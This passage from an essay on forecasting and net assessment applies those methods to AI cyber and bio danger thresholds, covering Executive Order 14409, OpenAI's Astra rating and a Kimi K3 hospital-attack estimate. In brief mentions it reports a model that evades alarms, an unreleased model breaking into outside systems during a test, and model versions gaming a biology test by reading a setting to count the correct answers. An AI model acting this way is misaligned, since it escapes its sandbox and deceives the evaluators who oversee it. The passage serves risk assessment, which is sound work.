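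Desch is not persuaded, and cites a CIA study which found that the agency had made clear in its publications by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economy. He also says Marshall was wrong to believe that the Soviet Union was using its resources more efficiently than the United States. In 1991 Marshall told the CIA that one of his office's reports had been based mainly on the agency's estimates of Soviet defence programmes. Soviet prices were so artificial that economists still disagree about the true burden, so it is hard to say that either side was clearly right.

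The defenders have a better case in Soviet air defence. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) describes how Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus explained Soviet spending by history and organisation. The German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet leaders afraid of another attack from the west, and air defence had its own powerful branch of the armed forces. Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defences, many of them becoming obsolete, than on forces that could strike the United States. Marshall and James Schlesinger saw a chance to encourage this spending, because money spent on air defence could not pay for missiles.

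Robert McNamara, by contrast, assumed that Soviet leaders would see an arms race as pointless, as he did, and said in 1965 that they had decided not to compete in numbers. By 1975 they had 1,572 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had capped its own at 1,054. In this case, an analyst who studied how Soviet institutions behaved had an advantage over one who assumed they would be sensible.

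But Marshall did most of this work before he had an office to run, and his admirers chose the example after they knew the result. They also credit him with foreseeing China's rise and the effect of precision weapons on warfare. Schutte quotes a Chinese general who said his colleagues had translated every word Marshall wrote, which is good evidence of influence but not of accuracy. If an office makes 200 bold predictions and each has a 5% chance of coming true, it can expect ten successes, and nobody can tell whether it has any skill without also seeing the other 190 predictions.

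### Questions without outcome data

Net assessors can reply that Meehl's result doesn't cover most of their questions. He limited it to predictions with a few possible outcomes, and a formula's weights have to be fitted to many past cases. Parole records provide plenty of cases, but there has never been a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact or an epidemic that somebody started with an AI model's help. Meehl himself thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

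The lack of outcome data is a good argument against replacing the whole assessment with a formula, but a poor reason to trust the experts, because people also learn from outcomes. Recht points out that when the future is nothing like the past, experts have as much trouble predicting it as formulas do. The missing data should lower our confidence in both.

The reply also applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Burgess did not need outcomes to choose his weights, because he gave every factor one point. An assessor can likewise give equal weight to factors that experts have picked. Large questions also contain smaller ones that have answers, such as how quickly hospitals install updates, or whether a model that passes one hacking test usually passes a harder one. A formula can handle those, which leaves fewer questions to expert judgement.

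Tetlock's findings suggest a similar division of work. He told Knowledge at Wharton that political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting. A panel could therefore decide which factors matter and look for unusual facts that justify overriding the formula, and the formula could combine the factors.

### Ways to discipline judgement

The easiest precaution is to write down the assumptions. The Senate committee wanted intelligence estimates to set out the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind each competing view, and any changes since the last estimate. Lussier's three sets of assumptions about a European war are a good example.

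Rival teams can also help if the organisers choose them fairly. The committee recommended panels with a broad range of opinion, and the experience of the junior analysts shows that the sides should also be of similar standing. Members should probably write down their own estimates before they meet, so that the most forceful speaker doesn't determine everyone's estimate.

Fixing the weights in advance stops a panel from adjusting them to get the answer it likes. The panel should also decide in advance whether to add the scores or combine them another way. If every step of an attack is necessary, a high score on one step can't make up for a zero on another, so multiplying the scores makes more sense.

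The most demanding method is to give forecasts as numbers and score them later. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five teams forecast hundreds of world events, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A team led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers won. Tetlock has said the project showed that it was possible to find and train good forecasters, which his earlier work had not shown. This is the best evidence that judgement can improve when somebody scores it.

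The tournament's questions mostly concerned events less than a year away, and the organisers chose ones for which a sensible answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasts of catastrophes are much harder to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. If none happens, the first forecaster has done better, but the second's forecasts implied about an 8% chance of that outcome, so it doesn't settle which forecaster is more reliable. An assessor can instead ask forecasters about earlier signs that will be visible within months, such as whether a criminal group has used a particular model to write a working exploit. Poor forecasts of these signs are a reason to trust someone's disaster forecasts less, although good ones don't guarantee skill at forecasting disasters.

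### When a formula and a panel disagree

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model will take over a defended practice network at least once in ten attempts. Their formula averages the model's scores on three hacking tests. Of 40 earlier models with similar averages, 8 succeeded, so the formula gives a 20% chance. A panel of experts puts the chance at 60%.

Averaging the two estimates would give 40%, but the evaluators should first find out why they differ. They check that everyone is answering the same question, then ask the panel to write down each fact that makes this model different, and the panel lists three.

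The model has recently proved a difficult theorem, but the evaluators have not changed their estimate because nobody has checked whether mathematical ability helped earlier models attack defended networks.

The testers had also given the model only a tenth of the usual computing budget. This could be a broken leg, and it is easy to check, so the evaluators repeat the tests with the full budget. The model's average score rises. Of 40 earlier models with that new average, 14 succeeded, so the formula now gives a 35% chance of success.

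Finally, the panel thinks that the model is unusually good at avoiding alarms, which none of the three tests measures. The evaluators have an older test of this skill. Of the earlier models that went on to take over the network, 60% had passed it, compared with 30% of those that failed. The new model passes, which doubles the odds:

(35/65) × (60/30) ≈ 1.08, or a chance of about 52%

If the model had failed the test, the chance would have dropped to about 24%, so the panel took a real risk by naming a fact that others could check. The 52% may be slightly too high, because models that do well on hacking tests may also be good at avoiding alarms, so the calculation may count some of the same ability twice.

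If the panel still prefers 60%, the evaluators should write down both numbers, run the ten attempts and add the scores to each side's record. One result is weak evidence, but after 30 or 40 disagreements they should have a fair idea of how much weight to give the panel's overrides. Until then, if they can't check a claimed broken leg, they should stay fairly close to the formula and report the panel's number beside it.

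## Deciding whether a danger threshold has been crossed

A formula and a panel may both give a model about a 50% chance of taking over a defended network, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Suppose extra safeguards would cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth buying if the chance of danger is above 10/500, or 2%, so a company that waited until the model was probably dangerous would act far too late.

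Most government and developer rules define a level of capability and set consequences for reaching it, so whether those consequences apply depends heavily on how the definition is worded and who decides whether a model meets it.

### The classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting other officials.

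Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system.

As written, the order favours counting, because the agencies have to build a benchmark and set a threshold on it. But the same three agencies also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. They should therefore learn about both attack and defence, which Bracken says Cold War officials in Washington kept in separate departments. The order doesn't require them to combine the two when they set the threshold. If they don't, the threshold could stay the same even if hospitals began installing fixes twice as fast.

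The deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework was 1 August. The Next Web reported that a White House official described the framework as complete by then. But on 4 August, companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) called the current draft, so some details were probably still open. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and the order doesn't require it to, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out. The government has classified the benchmarks and the threshold, so outsiders can't check which models exceed it.

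Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order provides for no unclassified summary to Congress and no role for its auditors. By contrast, officials who approve drugs or set vehicle safety rules work from published criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy, that adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which exploits the government can detect.

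That reason justifies hiding the test questions more than hiding the threshold. The government could tell developers what to prepare for by announcing that the threshold covers any model able to take over a typical company's network in one attempt out of ten, without revealing how it tests for this.

Critics also disagree about how voluntary the system is. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that companies can't opt out of having the NSA assess their models and may never learn the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or 30 days is too short. Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, though, because the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities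 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Civilian testing seemed to be moving towards secrecy too. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, was about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Any such instruction was not fully effective or did not last, because CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July.

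### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's public Preparedness Framework has High and Critical thresholds. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which includes a score. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, at every level of severity, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

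On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the first time OpenAI had placed a model at that level. Astra's release began two days later.

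Reporters also learned in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A company that rewrites its rules while judging a model could change the threshold to suit itself. The two conditions were the same in both announcements, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have done this.

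The table compares the main evidence with the first condition.

| Evidence | Astra's result | Bearing on the Critical rating |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | Little: the flaws were known and had fixes, and Astra had probably seen some in training |
| OpenAI's newer version, with 20 recent flaws | 39% | Some: the flaws were still known ones, but Astra also found and used two unknown ones |
| Sandbox Bench, with 22 targets | 10 targets, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | More: all but one of the flaws were unknown, but the targets were components rather than whole systems |
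| Tests that OpenAI's experts supervised | Broke into a browser and an operating system | A lot: the flaws were unknown, the targets were well protected and the experts offered no ideas |
| Irregular's tests on real products | 86 of 226 challenges | Mixed: successes on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none against a fully hardened target |

The perfect score was the most newsworthy result but the weakest evidence that the threshold had been crossed, because GPT-5.6 Sol had come fairly close to it on the same benchmark and OpenAI had rated Sol only as High. The expert-supervised tests distinguished the levels better because they came closest to measuring the capability in the definition.

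OpenAI still had to judge whether Astra met the definition, which refers to "many" systems without giving a number. Its experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular's result against fully hardened targets also counts against the Critical rating. The rating was probably right anyway, because treating a dangerous model as High would have been the worse mistake.

OpenAI's leaders also made the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the leadership can approve or reject its advice, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The Critical rating required stronger safeguards for Astra but did not prevent its release, and 25 days after its first warning OpenAI decided that the safeguards were good enough. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to matter more in judging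 the safeguards than in rating the model. The rating may even help with sales, since it shows customers that the model is unusually powerful.

### How OpenAI used scores in biology

For biology, OpenAI did set numbers, which it calls indicative thresholds. To judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the company used four tests of laboratory knowledge. It based three of the thresholds on a strong expert's score (roughly the 80th percentile) and the fourth on experts' most common answers. OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers so that a model would not look safe merely because it was trained to refuse.

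| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

On the third test, Astra is above or below the threshold depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. On the second test, Astra scored 45%, about nine points below the threshold. The test has 108 questions, so the margin of error is also about nine points either way, and the result barely shows that Astra is below the threshold. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution and said further laboratory studies could change the rating.

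Critical in biology means, among other things, that a model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat. Astra was below the threshold on all four tests OpenAI now uses for this. But the company said it was difficult to choose thresholds for the three new tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Because those thresholds are uncertain, Astra's results are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

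### Frameworks elsewhere

Other developers have also moved from simple thresholds towards written arguments. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. It now writes regular risk reports that bring together a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards. The rewrite also loosened an earlier promise to hold models back until adequate safeguards were ready. Writing the reports takes better reasoning than relying on a single score, but outsiders have less to hold the company to.

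Google DeepMind has kept its capability thresholds and added a safety case, an argument that a model is safe enough to release. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines the thresholds as critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches one. If a model does reach one, the company reviews the safety case before releasing the model to the public.

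A safety case breaks a main claim, such as "this model will not help criminals take over hospitals", into smaller claims that evidence can support. This makes it easier for a critic to find the weak point, but it can also make a weak argument look solid. If the main claim depends on four independent supporting claims, and the developer is 95% sure of each, the developer should be only about 81% (0.95⁴) sure that all four are true.

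On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration. It proposed requiring developers to write these structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI had acknowledged in September that the cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, whose failures engineers understand far better.

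The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to net assessment. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to write scenarios for severe harms, model how each could happen, and estimate how likely and how serious it would be. They also agree to define measurable risk tiers, based at least partly on capability, and to decide in advance which risks they would accept.

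A developer that took this seriously would have to consider attackers and defenders as well as scores. But the code allows estimates in words, so a company could write "moderate" where a forecaster would have to give a number that others could later check for accuracy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI. A large developer may therefore face a secret benchmark in Washington and a request for risk modelling in Brussels, and neither method has clearly become the standard.

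### Bright lines and overall judgement

A bright line is a rule fixed in advance, such as a score above which a developer must add safeguards. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to set one. Testers group tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and find the hardest group on which the model succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 10%. That group is the model's capability level.

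Suppose a model's success rates on five groups, from easiest to hardest, are 100%, 90%, 40%, 12% and 0%. With a cut-off of 10% the model is at level 4, and with a cut-off of 50% it is at level 2. The choice of cut-off should depend on whether the attacker can fail and retry without being caught. Irregular then compares the result with a threat model, which may list several combinations of skills that would each be enough for an attack. The AI model is dangerous if it has any one of these combinations.

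Developers can plan for a clear threshold, and outsiders can check whether a company kept to it. The company also commits to the threshold before it knows how much money a delay would cost. This early commitment is probably the best argument for such a threshold, since people easily find reasons for a release they already want.

Benchmark thresholds also become less useful as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) described this problem in July, and OpenAI has since retired the two benchmarks it used to identify High cyber capability because models had come too close to the maximum score. Developers can also game a threshold, and models sometimes do so without anyone intending it. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some early versions of a model used the name of a setting on the test computer to work out how many answers were correct.

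A new proposal relies on an even simpler measure. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) reports that they would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that they refer to perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a standard for measuring progress. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

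Perplexity is easy to measure and could make a good early warning, as long as everyone uses the same text and the model hasn't seen it before. But two models with equal perplexity could differ greatly in hacking skill, and perplexity doesn't measure anything about defenders. Downes himself thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits.

Overall judgement can take account of facts that a threshold leaves out, such as Irregular's failures against hardened targets or a sudden improvement in hospital security. It is also easier to skew, especially if the people who judge a model's danger are also responsible for its revenue.

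A sensible rule could start precautions at a low threshold and require a written judgement to lift them. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical level. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, which is tolerable if the burden of the safeguards is far smaller than the harm they prevent. The written judgement should include probabilities that others can check later, and at least some of the people who sign it should have no stake in the release.

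### A one-page example

The assessment below concerns Kimi K3, because AISI and CAISI have published its results. The criminals, the hospital and all the figures about them are invented.

- **Question.** Four criminals have a working password for one staff account at a 300-bed hospital. How likely are they to take control of its whole network within 14 days if they use Kimi K3, and how likely with the older open-weight models they already have?
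- **Tally.** By itself, Kimi K3 completed one attack in ten on an undefended practice network, and averaged 17 of 32 steps. It did not gain full control through any of 41 known browser flaws.
- **Checks.** One success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The practice attack started from inside the network, as this one does. Nobody helped the model when it got stuck, so the test may understate what it could do for this group.
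- **Users.** The group has broken into small firms before. One member is a good programmer and would notice most wrong answers, but none of them knows hospital systems. They would find a technical route to full control 40% of the time with their older models and 65% of the time with Kimi K3.
- **Defenders.** The hospital has a commercial alert system, but nobody watches it at night or at weekends. Staff would notice the group and remove it in time in half of all attacks. Kimi K3 would make the group faster but also noisier, and the assessment assumes that these effects cancel out.
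- **Asymmetries.** The group can try another hospital if it fails, while the hospital has to stop every group. The hospital can't shut down its systems for long without harming patients. Nobody can withdraw the model.
- **Trend.** The group could switch to the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. The hospital will not get a new security budget until April.
- **Judgement.** The chance of a takeover is 0.65 × 0.5, or about 33%, with Kimi K3 and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, without it. The first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%.
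- **What would change it.** If night and weekend cover raised the chance of removing the group to 75%, the 33% would fall to about 16%. A model that raised the group's technical success to 85% would increase it to a little over 40%. Ten attacks on a copy of the hospital's network, with staff responding, would replace the weakest guesses with evidence.

Paying someone to watch the alerts at night would more than cancel the advantage the criminals gain from Kimi K3. A benchmark couldn't have shown this, and a hospital manager can act on it before anyone agrees on a threshold.

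A regulator could also reach opposite conclusions from the tallies on this page. A rule covering any model that can complete the practice attack once in ten attempts would include Kimi K3, but a rule based on the browser flaws would not. Both rules would be clear and easy to check, but neither would show that the model raises this group's chance of success by about 13 percentage points.

The estimate is crude. It treats technical skill and avoiding detection as independent, but skilled groups are usually harder to detect, so 33% may be too low. It also covers only one group and one hospital. To decide whether to release the model, a developer would need similar estimates for other attackers and targets, and a guess at how many attacks of each kind to expect. If this group attacked 100 such hospitals a year and each takeover caused $20 million of harm, a 12.5-point increase in its success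 rate would add $250 million of harm a year. The developer could then compare that figure with the cost of safeguards.

### Who could do it, and how quickly

Five or six people could probably write such a page. The group would need to include someone who tests models, someone who has responded to real break-ins, an analyst who follows criminal groups, a person who runs hospital networks and a forecaster to track the probabilities. Few organisations employ all of them. The NSA knows a lot about attackers, CISA works with hospitals, and AI companies can see how people misuse their closed models.

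CAISI could bring them together, but it had only about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, according to the think tank IFP. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads, by IFP's estimate, so a team of six would cost $2.1 million, or about a seventh of the current budget. Access to models can be as much of a problem as money. CISA still did not have Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

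Independent groups could do part of the work inside companies. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and monitoring. This brings outside assessors closer to the evidence, but it doesn't cover hospitals or criminal groups. OpenAI has also backed mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and a California bill to support independent safety assessments.

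The team could prepare most of the page before a model appears, because criminal groups and hospitals change more slowly than models. It could then add the new test scores and publish a provisional judgement within about three days, much as Remler recommends for government reports. Tests against live defenders might take another three weeks. For a closed model whose developer cooperates, this schedule would fit within the 30 days in Trump's order. For an open-weight model, the provisional judgement may be the only one ready before the weights are released, unless the developer gives testers early access.
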